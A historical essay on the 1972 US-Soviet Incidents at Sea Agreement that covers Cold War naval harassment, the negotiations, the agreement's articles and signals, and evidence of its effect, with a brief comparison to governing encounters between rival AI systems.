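# The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model for restraint in AI

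## What was dangerous about everyday contact between the US and Soviet navies?

The Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas (INCSEA) governs how American and Soviet (now Russian) warships and military aircraft behave when they meet. By the late 1960s, these meetings had become frequent and rough. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit visit. It is still in force, and it does not limit either side's fleet or close any part of the ocean.

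An encounter here means any meeting at close range, planned or not, between the ships, aircraft or systems of two parties. An incident is an encounter that causes, or nearly causes, harm or a hostile response that neither government had decided on. Most Cold War encounters ended harmlessly, with some photographs. But David Winkler, the leading historian of the agreement, lists some 250 adversarial encounters, according to Bogart's review of his book *Incidents at Sea*.

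### Why the ships came so close

Neither navy could order the other off the high seas, the waters beyond any state's territorial sea, because they belong to nobody. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas put that customary rule in writing and gave warships there immunity from every government but their own. A Soviet destroyer therefore broke no law merely by being a few hundred yards from an American carrier, and neither did an American carrier by exercising off the Soviet coast. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, traces the daily contact between the two forces to this freedom.

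In the 1950s the most dangerous contact was in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to detect Soviet radars, and Soviet fighters shot at them. McKinney (2019), in another review of *Incidents at Sea*, puts the death toll at more than a hundred airmen. Satellites took over much of this work after 1960. But in July 1960 the American submarine George Washington fired a Polaris ballistic missile from under water, which persuaded Soviet leaders that navies were not obsolete in the nuclear age. The Soviets first sent spy ships built to look like trawlers, which stayed near American carriers, and then built an ocean-going fleet. Moss, a historian at the Naval War College writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that Winkler attributes the incidents that followed to Gorshkov's naval build-up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and to the American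 war in Vietnam, which brought the two fleets into the same waters.

Warships had several reasons to sail close to the other side's ships. One was to gather intelligence. In *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, Streifer and Sabitov (2020) retell the account of a Soviet captain, Anatoly Sobolev, who recalled that intelligence officers aboard his destroyer wanted pictures of a new type of American escort ship, which meant going within 200 or 300 metres of it. Submarine hunting was another reason, since a carrier group searching for a submarine was an obvious target for interference. A third was to show resolve. After one collision, State Department officials guessed that Moscow might be protesting against the escalation in Vietnam, or retaliating for the American buzzing of Soviet ships on their way to North Vietnam. McKinney complains that Winkler's history uses almost no Russian sources,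 so much of what English-language readers know about Soviet motives is what Americans supposed at the time.

The harassment was physical. In shouldering, a captain brings his ship against another, or nearly against it, to force it to turn away. Crews also staged mock attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other ship, as Smith explains in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Pilots flew attack runs without dropping anything and passed low over decks. At night, crews shone searchlights at the other ship's bridge, making it harder for the people steering to see. Captains also cut through formations, which is hardest on aircraft carriers because they have to hold a steady course into the wind while planes take off and land.

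Western navies did some of this too. Shouldering was a standard American response to a shadowing ship. According to Hansard, a member of the House of Lords asked on 11 November 1970 whether NATO ships ever stayed close to Soviet exercises. The defence secretary, Lord Carrington, replied, "we also do this but at very safe limits".

### Three cases

On the morning of 10 May 1967, the American destroyer USS Walker moved between the carrier USS Hornet and a Soviet destroyer that had been shadowing the carrier in the Sea of Japan since the day before. One observer counted fourteen approaches within 100 yards over the next two hours, two of them within fifty feet, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016). At 11:06 the two destroyers' hulls rubbed together for about a minute. The collision tore an antenna, dented a vent and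 mangled a paint locker on Walker, and left a whaleboat on the Soviet ship hanging in the water. The next afternoon a second Soviet destroyer, the Gordyi, collided with Walker after several attempts to get past it to the carrier. That collision left a six-inch hole above the waterline in Walker and an eight-inch one in the Gordyi. Neither collision seems to have injured anyone.

American accounts name the first Soviet ship as the Besslednyi. Streifer and Sabitov use Sobolev's memoir to make a good case that it was his ship, the Veskii. Sobolev also blamed Walker, saying it ran into his ship at about 28 knots.

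Each side took the other's preparations for a collision as proof that the collision was planned. The Americans noticed that the Gordyi had shut its hatches and secured its lifeboat beforehand. The Gordyi flashed an accusation at Walker's captain within two minutes of the impact, and he thought it must have been written in advance. Gorshkov pointed out in the newspaper Izvestia that Walker had approached with its fenders already over the side. All of these observations could be accurate, since after the first day any sensible crew would have prepared to be hit.

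A year later, on 25 May 1968, a reconnaissance version of the Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several very low passes by the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea. Station HYPO's *The time a Soviet TU-16 (BADGER) bomber crashed into the sea* (2026) describes how Commander Russ Dickens, waiting in his aircraft on the forward catapult, saw the top ten feet of the bomber's tail go by ahead of him. If that was all he could see, the rest of the Soviet aircraft was below the level of the flight deck. After its last pass, the bomber stalled, hit the water and exploded, killing everyone aboard, six men according to Cenciotti's *That Time A Soviet Tu-16 Badger Crashed Into The Sea* (2016). Nobody had fired at it. If it had stalled a few seconds earlier or later, it might have hit the carrier.

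The third case involved a British carrier, HMS Ark Royal, which was launching aircraft between Malta and Crete on the night of 9 November 1970 when a Soviet destroyer approached from its starboard bow. The defence minister Lord Balniel told the Commons two days later that Ark Royal had put its engines full astern but still struck the destroyer's port quarter (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 November 1970*). The collision threw seven Soviet sailors into the sea, and two of them died. Ark Royal, which was only slightly damaged, stopped flight operations and joined the Soviet ships in the search. Earlier the same day, the destroyer had passed close enough to the carrier's stern to be photographed, and The Press ran the photographs under the heading *INCIDENT AT SEA* (1970).

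The following day Moscow accepted an American offer, open since the spring of 1968, to hold talks on safety at sea. The timing suggests that the two deaths influenced the decision, though these accounts cite no Soviet document about it.

### Two routes to war

The first fear was that a captain would mistake a mock attack for a real one, since a mock attack works by looking real. He sees a bomber on an attack course or torpedo tubes swinging towards him, and has seconds to decide whether the attack is real. If he waits and is wrong, he may lose his ship. Today's standing rules for American forces oblige a commander to defend his ship against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and Moss asks at what point a fast pass at deck level demonstrates such intent. The rules do not give a distance or a speed. In a reader's comment under the Naval Historical Foundation's article, a man who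 described himself as an electronics technician on Hornet in 1967 wrote that he saw ammunition stacked ready beside the gun mounts while the Soviet torpedo tubes pointed outward. This is one man's memory, decades later, but it describes two crews close to firing.

A more dangerous encounter had already taken place during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 had to surface at night to recharge its batteries and found itself surrounded by American destroyers, with anti-submarine planes circling overhead. An account on the National Security Archive's website calls this the most perilous moment of the hunt for Soviet submarines. B-59 carried a nuclear-armed torpedo, and its officers had to work out in the dark whether they were being harassed or attacked.

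The other fear was political. If a collision killed fifty sailors on camera, leaders who didn't want a fight might still feel bound to respond. The Walker collisions killed nobody, yet Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested giving American captains guidance on protecting their ships that included using their weapons. Senator John Tower wanted the Pentagon to review its plans for the use of force. Gorshkov ridiculed Ford and added that it was not hard to imagine what would happen if warships began shooting when they collided. The Americans shared that worry. McKinney reports that the Soviets apparently feared that one of their own young officers might rashly start a superpower showdown. The spy trawlers had posed less of this risk because they were unarmed.

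*Accidents and Crises* (Bouchard, 1988) describes a decade of growing concern, and a spate of studies, about accidental incidents setting off a war. *Escalation at Sea* (Bowers, 2018) concludes that clashes in maritime East Asia are to be expected but that sustained escalation from them is unlikely. The events before 1972 fit the second study's conclusion better, at least in terms of deaths. More than a hundred airmen died in the 1950s and no war followed. When two sailors died off Crete, the British government expressed regret. In those cases, governments had time to choose restraint. A mistaken attack is the more serious of the two dangers because a captain who mistakes a mock attack for a real one fires before his government knows about it.

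### No line to hold

Contact between US and Soviet ships had no clear marker of restraint like the one for nuclear weapons. Everybody can tell whether a state has used a nuclear weapon in war, and each year since 1945 without such use has made that marker easier to recognise. At sea, the ships met day after day, so there was no first encounter to forbid, and the danger rose gradually as the distance between them shrank from 300 yards to 100 yards to fifty feet.

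The two governments could have created a line by banning close contact altogether, but they would have had to give up the surveillance and submarine hunting that the ships were there to do. In November 1971, between the two rounds of talks, Sonnenfeldt (1971) insisted in a White House memorandum, *NSSM ON US-SOVIET INCIDENTS AT SEA TALKS*, that the American position must protect the country's operational and intelligence interests. A fixed minimum distance would have been a more modest line, and the negotiators disagreed over whether to draw one.

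A prohibition, or bright line, forbids a whole capability or use, so that any violation is visible and clear-cut. A rule of conduct is narrower and tells the parties how to behave during an encounter. It may forbid a particular act, such as a mock attack, while leaving them free to own the weapon, to be in the area and to fight. INCSEA consists of rules of conduct. Diplomats also class it as a confidence-building measure, a step such as notice, contact or agreed behaviour that lowers the risk of war by mistake without limiting forces. In its summary of the agreement, the Federation of American Scientists lists these mistakes as accident, miscalculation and failure of communication.

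### The rules that already existed

Before 1972, every vessel was already subject to the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as the COLREGs or the rules of the road. These set out who gives way and what lights, shapes and sounds to use. When two powered ships are crossing, the one with the other on its right keeps clear, and the other holds its course and speed so that its movements stay predictable. An overtaking ship keeps out of the way of the ship it overtakes. A ship that cannot easily manoeuvre, such as a carrier launching aircraft, shows special signals so that others avoid it. The present version dates from October 1972 and did not take effect until July 1977 (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*), but earlier versions with the same basic scheme applied to the collisions of the 1960s.

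The scheme depends on both captains wanting to avoid a collision. A captain who wants to obstruct another ship can exploit it by placing his own ship on the other's right-hand side, which gives him the right of way. He can also falsely signal that he is having difficulty manoeuvring, so that the law is on his side if the ships collide. Nauticapedia's *Cold War Naval Confrontations* lists this trick among the daily risks of the period. Rules about steering and lights also do little to cover bombers or torpedo tubes aimed at another ship.

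Both sides broke the rules of the road and cited them against each other. The Gordyi accused Walker of violating them, and twenty minutes later Walker signalled back that the Gordyi had violated Rule 21 by not keeping its course and speed. After the Ark Royal collision, the Soviet armed forces' newspaper, quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *MOSCOW BLAMES ARK ROYAL*, said that the destroyer had priority because it was on the right, that the carrier had turned sharply across its path without signalling, and that the carrier's lights showing restricted movement came on only four minutes before the impact. London maintained that the lights were on while the carrier launched its aircraft and that the destroyer drove into its path. The dispute depended on when the lights came on, and no neutral body existed to find out. The Royal Navy held its own inquiry but did not publish it. In February 1971 a minister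 told Parliament that no blame attached to any of the navy's personnel (Hansard, *HC Deb 25 February 1971*).

### Why the case interests people who study AI

Some people who treat the agreement as a model for AI see a direct link, because navies now send out ships and aircraft with nobody aboard. CIMSEC's *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* (2023), from a maritime security think tank, argues that encounters escalate through very local misperceptions, and that uncrewed and autonomous craft change what shapes those misperceptions, including communications and each side's awareness of its surroundings. Others are drawn to the agreement because the problems have a similar structure. States and companies run AI systems all day, for ordinary and mostly lawful purposes, in places where they meet the systems of rivals. Few would give these systems up, and it is hard to name one visible act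 that separates safe use from dangerous use. Two hostile navies in much the same position agreed on rules for their encounters, though they had some advantages, since a destroyer is easy to see, flies a flag, and has a captain who answers to an admiral.

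## What does the 1972 agreement require, and what did its negotiators leave out?

INCSEA has ten articles and fills only a few pages. Most of it covers immediate decisions by captains and pilots, such as how close to come, which flags to hoist, and where not to point a gun. At least one omission was deliberate, since the American side refused to include minimum distances.

### The negotiation

The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, but the delegations did not meet for another eleven months. The US government spent part of that time deciding what it wanted. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971), dated 19 February, gave the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA until 8 March to set out the issues, estimate the Soviet position and draw up a negotiating plan. They were to pay particular attention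 to the military and intelligence factors. Nixon's decision followed on 26 May, according to FAS's list of his directives. The American delegation's instructions did not cover most of the problems between the two sides' aircraft.

John Warner, then Under Secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation at the first round, in Moscow in October 1971. At the end, the heads of both delegations signed a provisional text, subject to their governments' approval. The White House papers containing Sonnenfeldt's memorandum describe this text as meeting all the major American objectives. Warner thought the result was due partly to the Soviets' willingness to postpone the questions about aircraft that he was not allowed to discuss. He expected them to withhold final approval until a second round had dealt with those questions, and to want some American concession in return.

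In *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, Kissinger (1971) ordered another study, due on 8 December. It was to estimate what the Soviets would say about American military aircraft flying near Soviet aircraft and ships, and to weigh whether to settle what the Moscow talks had already produced before raising new issues. Nixon also wanted advice on whether the agreement should be an understanding between the two navies or between the two governments.

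The second round took place in Washington in May 1972, days before Nixon left for the summit. Under the final text, pilots are to be careful in approaching aircraft as well as ships, so the Soviets got something on the subject that Warner had been unable to discuss in Moscow. The two sides chose an agreement between governments, which, unlike a treaty in the American constitutional sense, did not need the Senate's consent. Warner, by now Secretary of the Navy, and Gorshkov signed it on 25 May, and it entered into force the same day, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*. The agreement renews automatically every three years, and either side can leave on six months' notice.

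Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, points out that the negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each. He credits the naval staffs who negotiated it and their success in keeping the subject out of politics. That seems right but incomplete. Officials in Washington had worked on the American position for months before each session, and the summit between Nixon and Brezhnev gave both governments a deadline. The limits on nuclear missiles that the two leaders signed that week took most of the attention.

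### Who the agreement covers, and where

Article I defines a ship as a warship or a naval auxiliary of one of the two countries. The definition of a warship comes from the 1958 Convention on the High Seas (English text reprinted in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974). A warship must belong to a state's naval forces, carry the outward marks of its nationality, be under the command of a commissioned officer whose name appears in the Navy List, and have a crew under naval discipline. Auxiliaries are the other ships that fly a naval flag, such as tankers and supply ships. An aircraft is any military manned craft, heavier or lighter than air, except spacecraft. The definitions of warship and aircraft both presuppose people aboard, which caused no difficulty in 1972 but does now that navies use drones. The article also defines a formation as two or more ships in an ordered arrangement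 that proceed together and normally manoeuvre together.

The agreement was only between the United States and the Soviet Union, so its rules would not have covered the collision involving the British ship Ark Royal, which happened just before the Soviets agreed to talk.

The agreement also applies only outside territorial waters. Its original title referred to the high seas, a term that later law complicated by giving coastal states economic zones up to 200 nautical miles wide. An instruction by the U.S. Navy (2021) cites the agreement under a newer title, which refers to waters "outside the limits of the territorial sea", and lists a 1998 exchange of diplomatic notes among the amendments. The new wording probably dates from that exchange, and it removes any doubt that the rules apply in the economic zones.

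The signals are harsher inside the territorial sea. The American edition of the International Code of Signals (U.S. Coast Guard, 2020), a book of standard messages between ships, has an appendix of special signals for American and Russian naval vessels. Most are polite requests and statements of intent. The appendix then lists signals that Russian warships use towards foreign vessels in Russian waters. One is a demand to leave at once or face "a force of arms". Two series of three explosions mean that a submerged submarine has ten minutes to surface.

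### What ships must do

Article II requires each government to instruct its captains to observe the letter and the spirit of the rules of the road. It had to mention the spirit because a captain could obstruct a carrier while following the letter of those rules. It also recognises that both navies' freedom to operate on the high seas rests on international law, so neither government had to concede that its ships had been anywhere they should not have been.

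Article III contains most of the rules for ships. Ships operating near each other must stay "well clear" to avoid the risk of collision, except where the rules of the road oblige one of them to hold its course and speed. A ship near the other side's formation must not hinder that formation's changes of course or arrangement. This rule addresses the old practice of cutting through a carrier group. Formations, in turn, may not manoeuvre through busy areas where ships follow internationally recognised traffic lanes.

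The rule on surveillance treats spying as a normal activity and regulates it. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the wording alongside that of later agreements. A ship watching another must keep a distance that avoids the risk of collision, and must avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ship it watches. In sailors' language, embarrassing a ship means hampering its movements. The watching ship must also act early and clearly to avoid doing either, but it does not have to leave or explain its presence.

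Ships manoeuvring in sight of each other must signal their operations and intentions, using the rules of the road, the International Code of Signals or signals that the two navies agree on. In the International Code, short groups of letters stand for fixed messages, so Russian and American crews can communicate without a common language. Article VI allowed the two navies to try out additions to the code, and the American edition has about fifty. Some are routine, such as TX 1, "I am engaged in fisheries patrol". Others deal directly with the misunderstandings of the 1960s. UY 10 means that a ship is testing its gun systems and UY 11 its missile systems, so that the other crew will not mistake a moving gun or launcher for the start of an attack. The blog post *Incidents at Sea* picks out ZL3, "your signal has been received but not understood", from the table of signals in a 2008 US Navy instruction.

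The agreement forbids three acts outright. A ship may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers, torpedo tubes or other weapons towards a passing ship of the other side, launch any object towards it, or shine searchlights or other powerful lights on its bridge. These were routine forms of harassment before 1972, and the agreement names each of them instead of relying on a general duty to behave well.

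The last part of Article III protects ships that cannot easily turn. Ships must stay well clear of, and not hinder, any ship that is launching or landing aircraft or resupplying from another ship under way. A warship refuelling at sea steams steadily alongside a tanker, connected to it by hoses, and is even less able to manoeuvre than a carrier.

### What pilots must do

Article IV requires aircraft commanders to use the greatest caution and prudence when approaching the other side's aircraft and ships, especially ships that are launching or landing aircraft. It also forbids simulated attacks on aircraft or ships, aerobatics over ships, and dropping objects near ships in a way that endangers them or other shipping.

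The duty of caution for pilots is vaguer than any of the rules for ships. Captains can rely on the rules of the road and a century of practice about who gives way to whom, but a pilot who wants to photograph a destroyer has only a general instruction to be careful. The Tu-16 that crashed beside the carrier Essex in 1968 had flown below the level of the flight deck, which would clearly have breached the article had it been in force, but it is harder to say whether a pass at 500 feet would have.

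Article V adds two smaller duties. Ships in sight of one another must signal that they are about to launch or land aircraft. Aircraft flying in darkness or on instruments must show navigation lights whenever feasible, which leaves crews some discretion to keep them off.

### Warnings, complaints and meetings

Both sides promise to warn, usually three to five days ahead, of actions on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as missile firings. They send the warning over the ordinary radio broadcasts to mariners, so fishermen and merchant captains hear it too. The requirement covers only these dangers, so neither navy has to announce where its ships are going or that an exercise without live firing is about to begin.

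Article VII sets up a channel for complaints through naval attachés, who are serving officers posted to embassies. When there is a collision, damage or some other incident, the US Navy passes its information to the Soviet attaché in Washington, and the Soviet Navy passes its own to the American attaché in Moscow. This lets the navies complain to each other privately and in professional language, without a public exchange between foreign ministries. Article IX adds an annual review, at which delegations go through the year's incidents.

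The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. The two governments signed a protocol on 22 May, and it took effect that day (State Department, *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas, protocol to agreement*, 1973). Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, traces the protocol to the review, while the Federation of American Scientists traces it to the first meeting of a committee that the agreement had created. Both can be right, because the committee's job was to send its recommendations to the review.

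The protocol extends the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships, as Pedrozo says. Winkler's description of it as extending the agreement to merchant ships is too broad. Warships and military aircraft may not aim weapons at the other side's civilian vessels, or launch or drop objects dangerously near them. The two governments also agreed to tell their civilian ships about the safety provisions, but the civilian ships took on no duties towards the navies. A trawler captain who deliberately crosses in front of a carrier therefore breaks the rules of the road but not INCSEA, unless his trawler belongs to the navy.

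### The argument about distance

The agreement does not define "well clear" in yards. The Soviets proposed fixed minimum distances for encounters, but the US Navy refused, insisting that ships and aircraft simply follow the rules of the road. Moss, in his article for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way on this point in return for a promise that the parties could revisit it.

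Article X creates a committee to consider "the practical workability of concrete fixed distances" between ships, between aircraft, and between ships and aircraft. The committee was to meet within six months and report to the first annual review. The article gave the Soviets a place to raise the matter and committed the Americans only to discussing it. The discussions never produced a fixed distance, and Moss described the question as still unresolved 45 years after the signing.

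The United States had good practical reasons to refuse a fixed minimum distance, whatever part each played in the decision. A safe distance depends on the situation. A ship 500 yards behind a slow-moving tanker in clear weather is in no danger, but a ship 500 yards in front of a carrier moving at 30 knots has only half a minute to get clear. A captain could also treat a number as permission. If the limit were 500 yards, he could obstruct the carrier from 510 and say that he had kept the rules. A limit around every warship would have amounted to a small closed area of ocean that moved with the ship, which is awkward for a navy that insists on the freedom of the seas. It would also have pushed American surveillance ships and aircraft further away from Soviet vessels, and the White House wanted to protect the intelligence they collected.

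The Soviets also had good reasons for their position. A fixed distance is easy to put into an order, and a nervous young officer can easily obey it. It also helps the other captain judge what is happening, because someone who breaks a known limit has done something unusual. Under a standard of good judgement, each captain decides for himself how close is too close, and their navies may have different ideas about it.

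Russian officials have not dropped the idea. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet who then chaired the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained that the agreement did not specify how close the two sides could come to each other. Moss thinks the Americans should reconsider, at least for aircraft approaching ships or other aircraft. He argues that aircraft with modern sensors need not come close to see, that radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure, and that cameras make violations easy to document.

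His proposal is stronger for aircraft than for ships. Ordinary traffic can bring two ships close together, and the rules of the road already guide their captains. A fast jet has no comparable reason to pass within 200 yards of a destroyer. The other objection, that pilots would treat the limit as permission to fly right up to it, remains even with better measurement. The parties could deal with that by keeping the duty of caution and adding a minimum distance.

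### Submarines and lasers

The agreement has no rules for encounters between submerged submarines, probably for two reasons. The rules of the road rely on lights, shapes and sounds that other ships can notice, but submarines are useful because they go unnoticed, and one that signalled its intentions would give away its position. Both navies also sent submarines to follow the other side's, and a rule about how closely to follow would have required each government to discuss operations it did not admit to.

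The agreement addresses submerged submarines only by requiring ships that exercise with them to show the International Code signals that warn others of them. The edition of the Code that the U.S. Coast Guard hosts also has special signals for submarine movements. RU 7 means "I am preparing to submerge", and RU 8 means that a submarine will surface within two miles of the signalling ship in the next half hour. Two submerged submarines following each other have no such protection, and the crews may not know how close they are to each other.

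The agreement omits lasers simply because navies had little cause to worry about them in 1972. Raynova notes that the American, British and German agreements with Moscow contain no clause on lasers, whereas all later agreements of this kind forbid using them in ways that could injure a crew or damage equipment. The existing ban on powerful lights arguably covers a laser that a ship shines at another ship's bridge, but it does not cover one that a ship points at an aircraft. The weakness of naming forbidden acts one by one is that somebody has to keep the list up to date.

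### Procedure or prohibition?

INCSEA leaves almost everything that matters in a war unregulated. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it does not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either side's forces. The Soviet Union could build as many destroyers as before, send them to the same places and have them follow the same carriers. No article covers when a captain may open fire, so each navy kept its own rules on self-defence.

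The agreement contains both procedures and prohibitions, though people often describe it as purely procedural. Much of the text consists of procedures, such as signals, warnings and reports, and of standards that call for judgement, such as staying well clear. But it also bans mock attacks, launching objects towards ships, shining lights on their bridges and performing aerobatics over them, and it allows no excuse for any of these acts. The rules of the road may require a Soviet captain to hold his course and so come closer to an American ship than he otherwise would, but nothing in the agreement would justify pointing his torpedo tubes at it.

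The bans also depend on the agreement's other provisions. A crew has to move a gun to test it, so the ban on aiming works much better when the crew can first signal the test with UY 10.

A ban on an act does not always give a clear line either. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), an order about recording encounters with foreign forces, gives the example of a simulated attack that takes place too far away for anyone on deck to see. The order also warns that an encounter that looks safe and professional by the navy's ordinary criteria may still violate the agreement, so commanders have to assess compliance separately.

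### A worked encounter

Suppose an American carrier is heading north in the open ocean on a clear afternoon in the 1970s. A Soviet intelligence ship, with a naval crew and a naval flag, has followed it since morning and is now 1,000 yards off its right-hand side, on the same course. The wind is from the east. To launch aircraft, the carrier has to turn right, into the wind, but the Soviet ship is in the way. The lettered signals in this example come from the American edition of the International Code, except for ZL 3, which comes from the US Navy's table.

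Ten minutes before the turn, the American captain must signal his plans. He hoists UY 1 with a course, which means "I am preparing to launch/recover aircraft" on that heading, here due east. He adds RU 3 with a number to say that he will begin a turn to starboard in about ten minutes. If his escorts will turn with him, he uses RU 5 to announce that the whole formation is preparing to alter course to starboard. At night he would send the same messages by flashing light. He must also give the Soviet captain time to react, and he may not use the turn to drive the other ship off.

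The Soviet captain answers with ZL 1, meaning that he has received and understood the message. If he has not understood, he can send ZL 3, and if he does not answer at all, the carrier can ask for an acknowledgment with ZL 2. In an ordinary crossing, the carrier would have to keep clear of him because he is on its right. But he has to act early because he is conducting surveillance, and he has to stay out of the carrier's way because he is close to it and it is about to launch aircraft. The sensible thing is to slow down and let the carrier turn ahead of him. He can send RT 9 and a distance in hundreds of metres or yards to tell the Americans that he will cross behind them.

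These rules have a weak point, because the duty to act early does not apply where the rules of the road require the watching ship to hold its course and speed. Until the carrier signals that it cannot manoeuvre freely, a captain on its right who refuses to turn can claim he was only following the crossing rule. Britain and the Soviet Union argued about this after the Ark Royal collision. The advance signals make the claim much harder to sustain, because they show that the other captain knew what was coming, but they help only if both ships record when they were sent.

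When the ten minutes are up, the carrier turns east. It raises a ball, a diamond and another ball in a vertical line, or at night shows red, white and red lights, to signal that its ability to manoeuvre is limited. It then holds a steady course while the aircraft take off. The Soviet ship stays behind it or off to one side, at a distance its captain judges safe. He may photograph every launch and record every radio and radar signal, but he may not aim weapons at the carrier, launch anything towards it or shine a searchlight on its bridge. The American pilots may not practise an attack run on the intelligence ship, perform aerobatics over it or drop objects dangerously near it.

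Suppose the Soviet captain acknowledges the signals but stays in front of the carrier. The American captain can send MH 1 to ask him not to cross ahead, and RT 6 to warn him that the carrier is manoeuvring and ask him to keep clear. If that fails, the American captain has to stop the launch and avoid the collision, even though he is in the right, because the rules of the road require both ships to act once a collision is close. The Soviet breach does not give him a right to shoot either, because an intelligence ship that blocks a launch is not attacking the carrier. He may still defend his ship against an attack, as he could before 1972.

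The carrier's officers then collect the log, photographs and radar plot and report the incident, for which the current American instruction gives them 15 days. A higher command assesses whether the encounter violated the agreement. The U.S. Navy wants its commands to report doubtful cases too, so that the staff in Washington can decide. The navy passes its complaint to the Soviet naval attaché. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes a real case from April 1980, when American officials protested to the attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin, about six alleged violations in eight days against the USS Harlan County, a landing ship that was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The American delegation raised them again at the annual review in Moscow the following month.

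The Soviet Navy may reply that the carrier turned without warning. Each side then has the other's account and its own evidence, but the agreement provides no court, neutral investigator or penalty. The Soviet captain's own admirals decide whether he faces any consequences.

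## Did the agreement make encounters safer?

INCSEA left each navy to discipline its own captains, so the only way to judge the agreement is by what happened at sea afterwards. Most people who have studied that record think encounters became safer. *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime*, a University of Maryland study, describes the agreement as largely successful after more than four decades, despite some deficiencies. This assessment is probably right, but the most precise figure supporting it is weak evidence. A crisis in 1973 and cases in which one navy changed its behaviour after the other complained provide better evidence.

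### The incident counts

Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer, writes that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement taking effect. I would not put much weight on this figure. He took it from a 2009 article on the South China Sea by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, and does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. He also cites McVadon's article for the Walker collisions, which he dates to May 1968, a year after they happened.

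The figure of a hundred incidents a year is also hard to reconcile with Winkler's list. According to Bogart's review of *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler lists about 250 encounters from 1945 to 1972 and adds over 300 reportable incidents since then. At a hundred a year, 250 incidents would cover only two and a half years, so the two counts must measure different things. Winkler's list probably contains the confrontations recorded in the archives, while the higher figure may include any close approach that a captain thought worth a complaint.

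Winkler's totals do not show much improvement either. They average about nine incidents a year before the agreement and about seven a year from 1972 to 2016, where his book ends. But the earlier total includes clashes with the forces of Soviet client states, and the later one includes incidents with China. The agreement also gave captains a new reason to write reports, because a navy needs them to complain to the other side's attaché, so the number of reports could have risen even as behaviour improved.

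Even the number of deaths is uncertain. McKinney's review of *Incidents at Sea* says that more than a hundred airmen died in the 1950s. Redden and Saunders's study for the US National Defense University, *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (2012), cites an account that puts American losses in the air between 1945 and 1960 at over 200.

The remaining evidence is the judgement of informed people. Winkler writes that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first decade, and McKinney reads Winkler's book as showing a dramatic decline in their number and severity. John Lehman, President Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. All three are American and rely mostly on American records, and a Soviet officer would have listed different incidents.

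No one seems to have counted the encounters that went well. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) notes that many meetings between navies pass peacefully. Unless we know how often ships met, we can't tell whether fewer incidents meant better conduct or just fewer meetings. Any improvement on the surface also may not have extended to submerged submarines, which the agreement leaves out at American insistence, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

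The war of October 1973 partly avoids this problem. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel seventeen months after Warner and Gorshkov signed the agreement, and the two superpowers backed opposite sides. Their navies had nearly 150 warships between them in the eastern Mediterranean, yet Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them and partly credits INCSEA. Fewer meetings cannot explain the lack of incidents. This is only one episode, and both governments had other strong reasons to be careful that month, but the conditions were much like those in which captains had harassed each other a few years earlier.

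### Was it the agreement?

Harassment had fallen once before without an agreement. Redden and Saunders describe a marked downturn at sea from late 1968 through 1969, which they attribute to several causes, including American expressions of concern. Incidents increased again in 1970, starting with Okean 70, a Soviet exercise with more than 200 vessels. A comparison that starts in 1970 or 1971 therefore starts from a period of increased harassment, and some of the later improvement might have happened without the agreement. The earlier lull also suggests that Soviet leaders could reduce harassment by order. But it lasted little more than a year, and the lull after 1972 lasted several years, which is some reason to think that the agreement made restraint more durable.

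Détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers in the early 1970s, is a rival explanation. It helps to explain why the two sides signed when they did, and perhaps why the first few years were quiet, but it cannot explain their conduct in the 1980s. Relations were bad after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and for a time INCSEA was the only direct contact between the two militaries. Yet Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that naval and air forces on both sides continued to behave correctly and professionally, with small exceptions.

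Soviet captains may also have become more skilled. According to Redden and Saunders, a Soviet interpreter said privately that Moscow accepted the American offer of talks because it was worried about its young officers. Practice would have made those officers safer with or without an agreement, but only gradually. It also would not have stopped deliberate harassment, such as aiming torpedo tubes at another ship, which was not caused by inexperience.

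The Soviet Navy also changed its strategy and began to keep its ballistic missile submarines in "bastions", waters near home where other forces could protect them. Fewer Soviet ships on distant oceans would mean fewer chances to get in the way of an American carrier. The timing does not fit the early improvement well, however, because Winkler describes the Soviets as still putting the strategy into practice around 1980. The change in strategy explains the 1980s even less well, although one might expect it to matter most then, because changes in US policy and strategy led the Americans to seek out the Soviet fleet and brought the two navies into greater contact again after the quiet years.

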